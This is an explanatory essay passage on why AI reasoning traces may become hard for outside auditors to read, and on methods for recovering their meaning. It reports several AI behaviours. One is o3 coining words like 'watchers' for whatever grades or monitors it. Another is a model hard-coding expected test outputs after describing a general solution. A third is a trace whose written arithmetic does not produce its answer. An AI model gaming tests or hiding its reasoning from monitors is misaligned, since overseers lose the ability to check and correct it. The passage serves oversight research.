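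DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier model that mixed English and Chinese in its traces, provides better evidence of a trade-off. When its developers penalized the mixing, the traces became easier to read, but the model performed worse.

Sullivan and Koller also ran an experiment with three small models on GSM8K. They trained five copies of each model by rewarding correct answers and five by having them imitate worked solutions. Other small models then read the beginning of each trace, without seeing the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to.

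| Model | Correct before training | After reward for answers | Traces compared with those of copies trained on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | Harder to follow |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | Harder to follow |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | About the same |

The second column includes problems that a model answered correctly before going on to another question. Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would ever solve, and much of what it learned was to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a task is new to the model.

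They also had the rewarded copies of each model read one another's traces. The Llama and Gemma copies predicted one another's answers less well than the copies trained on worked solutions did. The traces had apparently changed in different ways in each run, so even a copy of the same model trained the same way may interpret them poorly.

Three small models are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the test is crude. A reader who hasn't seen the question may fail to follow a trace because its words have changed meaning, because it is in plain English but leaves out details that were in the question, or because it is wrong. In one of the paper's examples of drift, a model asked about dog grooming confuses the cost of the grooming with the cost of the dog. That looks as much like a mistake as a new use of language.

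### What weaker readers get from a trace

Since legibility depends on the reader, researchers have also tested whether weaker models can use the traces of stronger ones. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026) collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They gave two small models varying amounts of each trace, from the first 2 per cent to the whole, and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. They averaged this accuracy over all the lengths to measure how much the trace helped.

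Here are seven of the twelve models, with a rank of 1 for the shortest or most helpful traces:

| Model | Correct | Rank for short traces | Rank for helping small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 | 7 |

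Roytburg and colleagues write that traces from the best and the most efficient models helped least. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, but Kimi-K2-Thinking tied for third in accuracy and its traces helped the most. Helpfulness correlated more strongly with trace length (+0.68) than with model accuracy (−0.39), so brevity seems to be a bigger obstacle than skill.

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether long traces help simply because they state the answer early and then keep checking it. When they excluded everything from the first appearance of the answer onwards, the ranking changed little. The ranking also stayed broadly similar when they adjusted for length, so longer traces weren't helping through length alone.

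An auditor needs to judge whether a trace is right, which is different from continuing it. In mathematics, the two were linked. When Roytburg and colleagues asked a small model to identify wrong traces on problems that most models had failed, it scored 0.80 on Kimi-K2-Thinking's traces and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of wrong traces the model caught with the share of its flags that were correct.) In graduate-level science, the link disappeared after an adjustment for length. The researchers think the small models lacked the facts to check the reasoning, however clearly it was written.

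They also tested three reward models, programs that developers use to score a model's output during training. Among correct answers, the scores were almost unrelated to how much a trace helped a weaker reader, so training on those scores would do little to make traces more helpful.

No people took part in these tests, and a person may have trouble with different things than a small model does. Several of the most helpful traces ran to thousands of tokens, with plenty of repetition and changes of direction, and a person might do better with less text.

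### The terse traces of GPT-6 Astra

Newer models write far less. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, compared reasoning from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with that of three other leading models on mathematics, science and programming problems. Astra's traces were the shortest. They look like this beside those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model:

| Step | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
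|---|---|---|
| Checking a division | "verify420261 /1014161 yes." | "101\*4161 = 416100+4161=420261 exactly" |
| Finding a + b + c | "(b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3" | "Since b != c, a+b+c = 3" |
| Counting electrons in C₁₂H₁₈O₆ | "valence48+18+36=102" | "C12\*4=48, H18=18, O6\*6=36 total 102" |

Astra's first line means that 420,261 divided by 101 is 4,161. The two smaller numbers have run together, so an outsider could easily read them as a single number just over a million. In the third row, Astra leaves out the number of electrons each atom contributes, a number any chemist can supply.

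The second row would worry an auditor more, because Astra's line omits the condition that b and c are different, which Sol's line includes. If b equals c, the equation still holds but the sum need not be 3. As with the pharmacist's record that didn't mention the patient's kidneys, an auditor can't tell from the text whether Astra used the condition without writing it down or overlooked it and reached the right answer by luck.

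Astra wrote less partly because it skipped elementary steps and partly because it made fewer failed attempts. Luo and colleagues divided each trace on the mathematics problems into passages and drew them as a tree, with a new branch wherever the model tried another approach or went back. Astra's median tree had 27 passages, compared with 60 for Sol, 96 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 136 for Claude Sonnet 5. All four went through a similar number of stages from start to finish, and Astra divided its effort between planning, calculating and checking in much the same proportions as the others. OpenAI's report on Astra describes a reduced "propensity and necessity for verbalizing its reasoning".

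Luo and colleagues then gave the traces, without their final answers, to other models that had to answer without reasoning themselves. Every reader model did nearly as well with traces from Sol or Opus as Sol and Opus had done. With Astra's traces, strong readers also came close to Astra's performance, but weaker ones fell short, especially Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Even these did much better with a trace than without one.

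Some readers gave a wrong answer even though the right one appeared in the trace. Luo and colleagues suggest that compression can make a trace too hard for a weaker model to understand. A simpler possibility is that the readers couldn't tell which of several numbers was the result, because the numbers in Astra's notes aren't labeled.

These results need some caution. OpenAI doesn't publish Astra's original traces, and Luo and colleagues say they cannot establish that the text they studied is the model's real internal reasoning. They use it as a stand-in because similar text from two open models resembled those models' real traces and supported nearly the same accuracy. The traces they passed between models differed in content and correctness as well as brevity, so something other than brevity may have held the weaker models back. Weaker models also didn't always do worse. GPT-5.4 Nano and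 DeepSeek-V4-Flash are about equally good at these problems alone, but they recovered different amounts from Astra's traces. Luo and colleagues did not run the more direct test of restoring the skipped steps and trying again.

### Working that leaves no text

When a model solves a problem without writing any steps, an auditor has no shorthand to expand. Xie and colleagues trained two models both with and without written steps, and their results give a rough idea of how often models can solve problems without them. The table shows the share of problems each version got right.

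| Problem set | Llama-3.2-1B, answer only | Llama-3.2-1B, with working | Qwen3-4B, answer only | Qwen3-4B, with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 41.7% | 97.2% | 93.3% | 100% |
| SVAMP | 43.7% | 63.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% |
| GSM8K | 21.2% | 53.5% | 38.4% | 82.2% |
| GSM-Hard | 5.0% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 50.2% |

The larger model, Qwen3-4B, needs almost no written working for MultiArith, while the smaller one gets more than half the problems wrong without it. On GSM-Hard, which uses larger numbers, written working more than triples the larger model's score. That fits the argument of Korbak and colleagues that a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text. But the same problem can require a written trace from one model and none from a more capable one. An auditor who learned to rely on the first model's traces might find that its successor doesn't produce them.

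Both models are tiny by current standards. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, has been tracking the properties that make them possible to monitor. Its paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

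Developers can also deliberately remove reasoning from the text. In Xie and colleagues' method, the model replaces stretches of up to five tokens with a single vector, a list of numbers that it reads in place of a word. This cut Llama-3.2-1B's visible reasoning from 62 tokens to 26 on average, while accuracy fell from 56.9 to 54.1 per cent.

Accuracy depended heavily on which text was replaced. On GSM-Hard, replacing random stretches cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 54.7 to 17.3 per cent, but it stayed at 51.8 per cent when the numbers remained as text. The finished method also tends to keep the numbers visible and absorb phrases such as "She needs". An auditor would then see much of the arithmetic but not what the quantities represented. No dictionary can expand a vector into words, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes intermediate reasoning less visible.

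Even a full written trace may not contain the steps that produced the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* reports that the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning rose from 0.5 per cent on problems needing 15 operations to 7.5 per cent at 20 and 31.6 per cent at 23. Training for twice as long did not change the pattern. The models may have done some of the work without writing it down, or made errors that happened not to affect the result. An auditor who checked only the final answers would have found nothing wrong.

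## Does the human explanation fit language models?

The evidence about people suggests an argument that reasoning traces will become opaque:

1. Length costs the writer something.
2. The reader whom the text serves shares the writer's context. For a trace, that reader is the model itself.
3. The writer loses nothing when an outsider fails to understand.
4. Words and their meanings can change, through repeated use among people and through training in models.

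In the human explanation, shorthand becomes opaque when writers are pressed to be brief and nothing depends on another reader understanding them. These conditions hold only roughly for people, since a doctor's unclear note can lead to a phone call asking what it means, or to a lawsuit. For models, developers decide how heavily to penalize length and whether anything depends on another reader understanding the reasoning trace. The argument therefore shows only that traces may become opaque under some kinds of training.

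### What brevity saves

A length penalty works much like the slow letters in the "zop" game. But not all training includes one, and a model rewarded only for correct answers gains nothing by being brief unless it reaches a length limit.

The penalty also applies to tokens rather than letters. Writing "Dg" for "Dog" saves a person a letter but saves a model no tokens, while leaving out a whole step saves every token in it. A length penalty should therefore encourage omission more than abbreviation. GPT-6 Astra's traces, which are short partly because they skip elementary steps, fit that expectation. This makes auditing harder, because omissions are harder to notice than abbreviations.

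### A reader with the same training

The model that reads a reasoning trace also wrote it and still has the full text available, so writer and reader share more context than any two colleagues do.

An auditor who has the question and the trace is also better off than most outsiders. Much of what a doctor's note relies on happened on the ward and never reached paper, but a model solving a mathematics problem has seen only the problem and its own working. What the auditor lacks is mainly what the model learned in training. (An agent that has spent hours in a company's files is more like the doctor, unless the auditor can see the files too.)

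Other models have learned much of the same material. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 study by Zhu and colleagues, who used only prompts to make models compress text into a form that models could read but people couldn't. Weak models also tend to struggle with the same traces. Roytburg and colleagues ranked twelve models by how much their traces helped a weaker model, and the ranking was nearly the same for two different weak models (correlation 0.90).

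Training can reduce this common ground, as Sullivan and Koller found with separately rewarded copies of Llama and of Gemma. But their rewarded Qwen copies, which had less to learn, read one another's traces better than copies trained on worked solutions did. So it isn't clear how much context two models share just because they started out the same.

### A model with a weaker colleague

Suppose a model had to stop partway through a problem and hand its trace to a less capable model, and its reward depended on whether the second model could finish. Confusing the second model would then reduce that reward, so we would expect the first model to write clearer traces.

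Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *Beyond Correctness*. They cut each trace written by Qwen2.5-7B at a random point between 30 and 90 per cent of its length and gave the beginning to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. The larger model earned 1 point if the smaller model reached the right answer and only 0.1 if its own answer was right, plus a small reward for correct formatting.

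| Mathematics test | Before training | Rewarded for its own answer | Rewarded mainly for the reader's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.1% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| MATH-500 | 71.0% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 46.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.8% | 11.6% | 14.8% |

Writing for a weaker reader usually did not make the writer less accurate, and on some tests it improved accuracy. But accuracy fell with some pairs of models. On MATH-500, a Llama writer with a smaller Llama reader scored 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the ordinary reward. The Qwen writer scored 74 per cent with a Llama reader, also below the ordinary result.

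The experiment also supports the claim that ordinary training does not keep a model's reasoning easy for outsiders to follow. Late in that training, the smaller model became worse at finishing the writer's traces, although the writer's own accuracy held steady.

However, a model can use another model's reasoning successfully without understanding much of it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models reasoning traces written by three open models. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the weaker models solved between 16 and 46 per cent of the problems alone, while the writers solved between 70 and 84 per cent. When the weaker models read the complete trace, the average gap between writer and reader fell to 0.17 percentage points. But when the readers had to answer immediately, 94.5 per cent of their first correct answers came only after the answer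 had appeared in the trace, so they may have copied it.

When the readers could continue the reasoning themselves, 88 per cent of their first correct answers came before the trace had stated the answer. This is better evidence of understanding, although the readers could have solved some of those problems unaided. It also suggests that a model could exploit Lee's reward by stating its answer early and working on afterwards. Such a trace would help a colleague finish the problem without helping an auditor check the reasoning.

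Earlier experiments with a different kind of reader found that legibility came with a large drop in accuracy. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. It solved about 60 per cent of grade-school problems, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. They called the difference a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, found an even larger gap, 22.3 per cent against 57.0 per cent. They suggest that part of the gap may have arisen because the model had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

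The tax may be larger in these experiments because the reader's task is harder. Lee's reader only had to finish honest work, whereas Kirchner's checker also had to reject solutions written to fool it. Kim and Lee avoided nearly all of the tax by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution for the checker, and the pair scored 56.9 per cent. The rewriter only had to keep the solver's answer, though, so its text could be easy to check without describing how the solver got there.

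Kirchner and colleagues also tested people with limited time, who became more accurate at checking the model's honest solutions as its training went on. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found their rewritten solutions easier to follow.

### Words that changed during training

Two people sorting tangrams can change what they call a figure within minutes. A model's weights normally stay fixed while it writes, so an abbreviation it introduces in one trace won't carry over to the next problem. Lasting changes in its shorthand have to come from training.

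The best evidence of such a change comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog. Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of the model o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before its safety training. Early versions rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator", but later ones used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be grading or monitoring the model rather than to anything in the task.

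These are coined terms, like "bed nine", the emergency team's name for a missed clot. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice them. The model also used "Redwood", the name of a research organization, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing. An investigator who took the name literally would think the model meant the organization.

It is less clear how common such changes are. Sullivan and Koller discuss RL's Razor, the hypothesis that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to what the model already does. If that is right, meanings should mostly stay the same unless a task requires new behaviour.

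### Copies of human notes

Something other than economy may explain terse traces. DeepSeek V3.2's wasteful abbreviations suggest that its clipped style imitates hasty human notes. If so, auditors face a familiar problem, and their experience with human shorthand should help.

People who favour this explanation add that nobody invents a language to solve a problem. Mathematicians invented notation for calculus, but they used it within ordinary language. The comparison with mathematicians is a little too reassuring, because a small addition to ordinary language can be enough to stop an outsider from understanding the text. Languages also change without anyone deciding to invent a new one.

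Imitation can itself produce text that few people can read. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist, built a translator for "Claudish", the compressed English of Claude and other coding agents. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Deng explains that Claudish terms such as "load-bearing" and "gated on" already existed in technical fields. But Claude can draw on the vocabulary of many fields at once, which one person may not be able to do. As a result, there may be no reader who knows all the terms in a passage, even if each term is familiar to someone.

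### Change without any saving

Those who expect meanings to drift, including Schoen, reply that a trace can become opaque without becoming more efficient. If the reward depends only on the answer, nothing makes the words in the trace keep their usual meanings. Imitation can explain where o3 got the word "watchers", but not why its use changed during training.

The change doesn't look like part of a general shortening of the traces either. In one test scenario, o3 wrote more and more about oversight while its traces stayed about the same length. Still, "watchers" is a convenient label for something that would otherwise take a long phrase, so brevity may partly explain that word.

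Repeated words are harder to explain as a way to save tokens. OpenAI's models have written phrases such as "disclaim disclaim", which use extra tokens and add no obvious meaning. These phrases may survive training because a weak length penalty does little to remove a few extra tokens. A developer may also pass them on by training a new model on an older model's traces.

### Why most models are still readable

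People who have read traces from many developers' models mostly find fairly ordinary English, with OpenAI's models as the main exception. If this training normally caused drift, we would expect to see it in most models.

The strongest contrary evidence was Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which reported frequent gibberish from DeepSeek-R1 and two other open models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspected that the company hosting R1 had set it up badly, and repeated the experiment with another host in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. In both experiments, R1 answered the same 100 graduate-level science questions three times each, and another model scored the reasoning traces, giving higher scores to less legible ones.

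| | Jose's host | nostalgebraist's host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the new traces scored above 5, but Jose had reported that 29 per cent scored above 7. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, 78 per cent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 per cent of those from the new host. Jose found this convincing and conceded that the paper had not properly supported some of its claims.

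Much of R1's gibberish was therefore more like bad handwriting than shorthand, because a fault had garbled the words. The correction also weakens the evidence that unreadable passages help models think. Jose had found that cutting traces off where they became illegible lowered accuracy by 53 per cent. That result may still be correct, but someone needs to repeat the experiment with models known to be running properly.

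The remaining exceptions may not be independent. GPT-5's traces contain some of the same odd words as o3's. If OpenAI trained one model on the other's traces, the two models count as one case.

Developers may also have trained the readable models to be readable. DeepSeek gave R1 examples of clear reasoning and rewarded it for keeping to one language, after R1-Zero had mixed languages. Anthropic reportedly let graders see some models' traces during training, then used traces from those models to train later ones. For most other models, outsiders don't know what the developer did.

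This reply is plausible, but it can explain almost any result. If an unreadable trace is taken as evidence that drift is normal, and a readable one as evidence that the developer prevented it, no trace can count against the theory. Developers' efforts also don't always work as intended. OpenAI's safety training for o3 included examples of reasoning, yet it seems to have made the repeated words more common.

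### How dense readable prose can be

A good essayist can fit far more into a sentence than most reasoning traces do, and readers can still follow. Models could therefore compress their reasoning a good deal before ordinary English became an obstacle. Kim and Lee's rewriter is encouraging because its solutions generally became shorter and better structured as it learned to satisfy the checker.

Terse traces aren't always hard to check. GPT-OSS-120B writes short traces that give weaker models little help, but when Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into its mathematics traces, a small model identified the faulty ones fairly well, scoring 0.83 out of 1. The small model scored 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's own mistakes, but those came from harder problems, which may explain some of the gap.

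The essayist, however, chooses what to leave out with a reader in mind. A length penalty does not distinguish between a step that any reader could fill in and one that only the model could. Whether dense traces stay readable therefore depends less on their length than on training that rewards the model for writing traces a reader can follow.

### Notes reread after ten years

Someone who opens their own notebook from ten years ago still knows the language and probably most of their abbreviations. But they have forgotten the circumstances in which they wrote the notes, so they can't tell who "J" was or what was happening on "Tuesday".

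A person rereading old notes needs to recall the events behind them, but a stored copy of a model, given the original question and trace, reads the trace as it did at the time. A successor model given the same text may use some of the words differently, as Sullivan and Koller's separately trained copies seem to have done, so it may need to work out what those words originally meant.

An auditor could in principle ask the original model what a word meant, if the developer has kept that model. The auditor would need to check the answer, because a model may produce a plausible explanation without using whatever guided its original reasoning. Some users report that OpenAI's models seem confused by their own odd words when users quote those words back to them. The words may still have had a meaning, since a model may handle a word differently in its own reasoning than in a user's question.

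### Where models differ from colleagues

The emergency team could coin "bed nine" because its members remembered the same patient, and they could tell from a puzzled look when someone didn't. Models have no such shared experience. A model in training typically gets one score for an entire attempt, so a right answer also reinforces words that contributed nothing to it, which is one way useless phrases could become habitual.

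People who work with models are building up this kind of shared experience on the human side. Deng reports starting to describe things as "byte-identical" after many hours with coding agents. Heavy users may therefore be able to read traces that a newcomer could not, which would make them poor judges of what an outside auditor can follow.

Before reinforcement learning begins, models also learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for strangers, which gives them a strong habit of using ordinary language. Developers can train them on clear examples again between rounds of reinforcement learning. A hospital team has nothing comparable during the years it spends developing its shorthand.

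Finally, a trace may contain repetition that means nothing. In one example, a model wrote the same 14-word phrase 14 times before moving on. People ramble too, but an investigator reading a ledger can usually assume the dealer had a reason for each entry. An auditor who assumes the same of a trace may read meaning into text that has none.

### Telling the explanations apart

Economy, imitation and drift lead to different expectations about what would happen if developers changed the training:

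| Test | Economy | Imitation | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the tokens that each odd form saves | Most forms save tokens, especially the common ones | Forms resemble human notes whether or not they save tokens | No consistent saving |
| Train without a length penalty | Traces lengthen and the shorthand fades | Little change | Meanings still change |
| Begin with plainer examples | Shorthand returns under the penalty | Traces stay plain | Traces start plain, then meanings change |
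| Repeat the training several times | Every run becomes shorter | The same familiar forms recur | Each run changes differently |

A developer could combine most of these tests by training the same model with and without a length penalty, starting from both plain and note-like examples, and repeating each training run several times. OpenAI's comparison of successive versions of o3 shows that meanings changed, but it did not include a matching version without the suspected cause.

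Researchers would also have to check that they had understood the words. If "watchers" means "graders", replacing it with "graders" in a partly written trace should barely change how the model continues. A large change would suggest that the translation was wrong or that the model depends on the particular word. They would also need to try harmless substitutions, because any edit might affect the continuation.

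The answer may differ between parts of the same trace. A length penalty could explain the missing verbs, imitation could explain the abbreviated names, and drift could explain a word like "watchers".

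## Methods of recovery applied to model reasoning

An auditor who must read an opaque trace now can't wait for developers to find out why it is opaque. Nearly every method that people have used to interpret human shorthand has some equivalent for a trace, but the methods supply different kinds of missing information. For example, a key explains words with a fixed meaning but can't recover a step that the model never wrote down.

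### A key built into the model

Someone who reads an old diary has to find or compile the key afterwards. A developer can write the key first and teach it to the model. Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, did so with three open models. They had noticed that traces are full of stock phrases such as "Let me reconsider", in which the first word or two make the rest almost certain. Writing such a phrase out token by token takes computing time but adds very little information. Their method has four steps:

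1. Collect traces that the model has written on a large set of problems.
2. Find sequences of tokens that keep recurring, and merge each sequence into a single new token, even if it spans several words.
3. Throw out merges such as "is the" and long runs of digits, and keep the 250 most frequent of the rest.
4. Train the model on worked solutions that use the new tokens.

Each new token has exactly one expansion, so a program can print the whole trace in ordinary English without guessing.

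On five sets of mathematics problems, the traces became 8.1 per cent shorter on average. Models that had the same extra training without the new tokens wrote traces of almost the same length as before, so the shortening came from the new tokens.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. For each of 15 combinations of model and problem set, Zhao and colleagues tested whether accuracy had stayed within two percentage points. It had in three cases, and in one it clearly fell, by 3.3 points. The key may well be harmless to accuracy, but the other 11 results were inconclusive, mostly because the problem sets were small (some had only 30 problems).

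Methods that cut or rewrite steps have much larger reported reductions in trace length, from about 20 to over 70 per cent, but they lose part of the content. The key keeps all of it, though a larger key doesn't necessarily shorten traces more. When the researchers removed the filter in the third step and kept 1,000 merges, one model's traces became 25 per cent longer early in training, and its accuracy fell from 63 to 40 per cent. The model now had two ways to write many common sequences and used neither consistently.

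The main limit of such a key is that it covers phrases an auditor could read anyway. It would not help with a word like "watchers", which o3 spelled normally but used in a new sense. It also fixes only the spelling of a phrase, so later training could still lead a model to write "Let's check" without checking anything.

A key might indirectly reduce omission. If "Wait, hold on" takes one token instead of several, a length penalty gives the model less incentive to leave it out. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, and they worked only on mathematics.

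### A designed notation

A developer can go further and replace English with an artificial language. Tanmay, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, trained small models to reason in a notation they call Mentalese, after the idea that people think in an inner symbolic language. Every step consists of an operation and an expression, and the rules forbid natural language. Here are four steps from their example, with a likely interpretation:

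| Step | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| `EQ: abs(180 - 5.5*w) = 110` | After w minutes, the hands of a clock are 110 degrees apart |
| `SOLVE1: w = 70/5.5` | This first happens about 12.7 minutes past six |
| `SOLVE2: w = 290/5.5` | It happens again about 52.7 minutes past six |
| `DIFF: t = w2 - w1 = 40` | The two times are 40 minutes apart |

An auditor can infer from the numbers that the problem is about a clock, because the hands are 180 degrees apart at six o'clock and the minute hand gains 5.5 degrees on the hour hand every minute. The auditor can't tell from the notation alone that w is a number of minutes, so they also need the original question.

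The researchers had GPT-4.1 write traces like this for about 40,000 mathematics problems, and trained their models to imitate them. Accuracy dropped substantially. They recovered most of it with reinforcement learning, using a reward that compares each correct attempt with the other correct attempts at the same problem:

reward = 1 + 0.1 × (longest − this attempt) / (longest − shortest).

If the correct attempts have 100, 150 and 200 tokens, they score 1.1, 1.05 and 1. A wrong attempt scores 0 however short it is, and a long solution is not penalised if it is the only correct one. The resulting models used a sixteenth to a quarter as many tokens as the original model and kept 90 to 98 per cent of its accuracy.

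The main advantage of such a notation for an auditor is that a program can recompute a calculation such as 290/5.5. But like aviation phraseology, the notation has no way to express doubt or the reason for choosing one approach over another.

Tanmay and colleagues also call the notation faithful, because its rules require every step to be necessary and sufficient. Those rules govern how the examples are written, and they don't establish that the trained model reaches its answers that way. The reward covers only the answer and the length, so the model could come to use an operation in a way that doesn't match its definition, although another part of the training discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

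### A weaker reader as the stranger

Under audit standards, an experienced outsider must be able to follow the working papers. A weaker model can take the outsider's place when the document is a reasoning trace. Roytburg and colleagues, for example, measured how much a partial trace helped small models reach the right answer.

A trace that gives the answer in its first line would score well on that measure without explaining anything. The researchers therefore also measured how evenly the help was spread over the trace. The two scores were negatively correlated (−0.51), so a developer who optimized only the first might make the second worse.

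Traces that help a reader continue the reasoning do not necessarily help the reader find mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into some traces for logic puzzles from law school admission tests and asked a small model to identify the faulty ones. The small model raised fewer false alarms on traces from models that scored well for helpfulness, but it did not catch more of the errors.

Developers can use a weaker reader in training as well as in testing. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known attempt in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each was correct. The prover had to get the verifier to accept correct solutions half the time and wrong ones the other half. The researchers then trained a new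 verifier on both kinds of solution and started another round. Including wrong solutions was meant to stop the verifier from accepting anything written in a confident style.

They also trained a prover for correctness alone. Its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds to judge each one became slower and less accurate. After several rounds of the game, people could judge the helpful solutions about as well as the original model's, and the prover trained in the game solved far more problems than the original model. Its accuracy was still about 20 percentage points below that of the prover trained for correctness alone, a gap called the legibility tax.

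The game worked only when the verifier was a suitable size. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power was good enough. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed either problem. Still, regulators also have to choose a reader when they define an "experienced auditor", and that choice affects what the writer may leave out.

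Kirchner and colleagues suggested separating the reasoning from the proof of correctness, and Kim and Lee later did this with a rewriter separate from the solver. The rewriter lost reward if it made a wrong answer look convincing. Its answer matched the solver's on 99.8 per cent of 1,024 test problems, and Kim and Lee call this agreement faithfulness.

Faithfulness in this sense covers only the answer, not the solver's argument. Kirchner and colleagues define legibility similarly, as letting a reader verify a solution regardless of the reasoning that produced it. That is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. Berndt's proofs let readers verify Ramanujan's theorems without revealing how Ramanujan found them.

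### Rewriting the trace in full

An auditor who wants to know what the model did needs an expansion of the trace itself. Language models can produce one on request, but part of the danger is that it will usually read well even if it is wrong.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the line "(b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0 so sum3". A capable model might expand it to "Since b and c are different, b − c is not zero, so a + b + c = 3." This is correct and much clearer, but it fills the gap that the auditor wanted to examine, because the original doesn't show whether Astra had considered the case in which b equals c. The expanding model took the condition that b and c differ from the problem, or from its own knowledge of algebra, and wrote it in as though Astra had used it. A model that is better at mathematics is more likely to make this kind of repair, so it may hide more of the original writer's mistakes.

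The auditor therefore has to check each added step separately, and different checks answer different questions:

| Question about the added step | How to check it here | What a positive result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | See whether the problem states that b and c are different | The argument is valid |
| Did the model write it anywhere? | Search the rest of the trace for the condition | The model had the condition available |
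| Does the model use it? | Allow b and c to be equal, and run the model again | The model usually takes the condition into account |

Whoever expands a model's shorthand into full prose should mark everything they add, as editors do with square brackets, and should be free to leave a passage unexplained. The auditor should keep the original alongside the expansion and hide the model's final answer from the person expanding it, because someone who knows the conclusion can nearly always find steps that lead to it.

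Luo and colleagues predict that expanding a compressed trace to include its missing steps would restore most of its usefulness for weak readers and make little difference to strong ones. Nobody has tested this on Astra's traces. Confirming the prediction would show that expansions are useful, but the added steps could still be invented, since an expander that can solve the problem could help a weak reader without looking at the trace.

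A fair test would give each weak reader the original trace, its expansion, or a solution that the same expander wrote from the question alone. If the last two helped equally, the improvement would have come from the expander rather than from anything it recovered from the trace.

### Redoing the work

Repeating a calculation is the most reliable check on a trace, and it can also show that a correct answer did not come from the written steps. Anwar and colleagues cite an example that Anthropic published about Claude Opus 4.5. A competition problem asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model derived 27903/32768 and then wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The true sum is 60,671, but 237 was the correct answer to the problem, and Anthropic suggests that the model had memorized it. Every symbol in that line is legible, but a reader would have to do the addition to discover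 the discrepancy.

An auditor can also compare a trace with what the model produced. In one of Anwar and colleagues' experiments, a small model often described a general solution to a programming task and then wrote a program that merely returned the outputs the visible tests expected. An auditor who read only the trace or only the program would have misunderstood what happened.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that monitors do better in practical settings when they can read the reasoning than when they see only the actions. It also finds that longer traces are usually easier to monitor. This suggests that shortening traces would make monitoring harder, although longer traces may be easier to monitor simply because they have more room for the relevant fact.

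A model's actions are especially useful for testing a guess about a coined term. Suppose a coding agent keeps writing "do the porch", and an auditor suspects that this means running the tests. If so, the agent's command log should show a test run soon after most uses of the phrase, and much less often at other times. If the agent runs the tests after nearly every change anyway, the log can't confirm the guess, and the auditor needs to find occasions when the agent didn't run them. An examiner tests guesses about a bookmaker's ledger in the same way, using published scores instead of a command log.

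### Two readers and one coined term

A reading that seems obvious to one person may not seem so to another, so it is worth having two people read the same passages separately. For example, they could each go through 100 uses of "scoreboard", one of the words whose meaning changed in o3, and decide whether each use refers to whatever is grading the model or to something in the task.

| | Second reader: grader | Second reader: task |
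|---|---|---|
| First reader: grader | 35 | 15 |
| First reader: task | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 uses. But each of them chose "grader" half the time, and two people who tossed coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa is therefore

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4.

The readers achieved 20 of the 50 agreements possible beyond chance, a kappa of 0.4. With only 100 uses, this estimate is rough, and a larger sample could easily give a kappa between about 0.2 and 0.6.

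At least one of the two readers must be wrong about each of the 30 disputed uses. Even if they are right every time they agree, their average accuracy can't be higher than 85 per cent, so it would be premature to define "scoreboard" as "the grader" in a glossary.

The disputed uses are the best ones to examine next. If most of them come from early versions of the model, the word probably changed its meaning during training, and the glossary needs separate entries for earlier and later versions. If they are spread evenly across versions, the readers may need clearer instructions, or the word may have no settled meaning.

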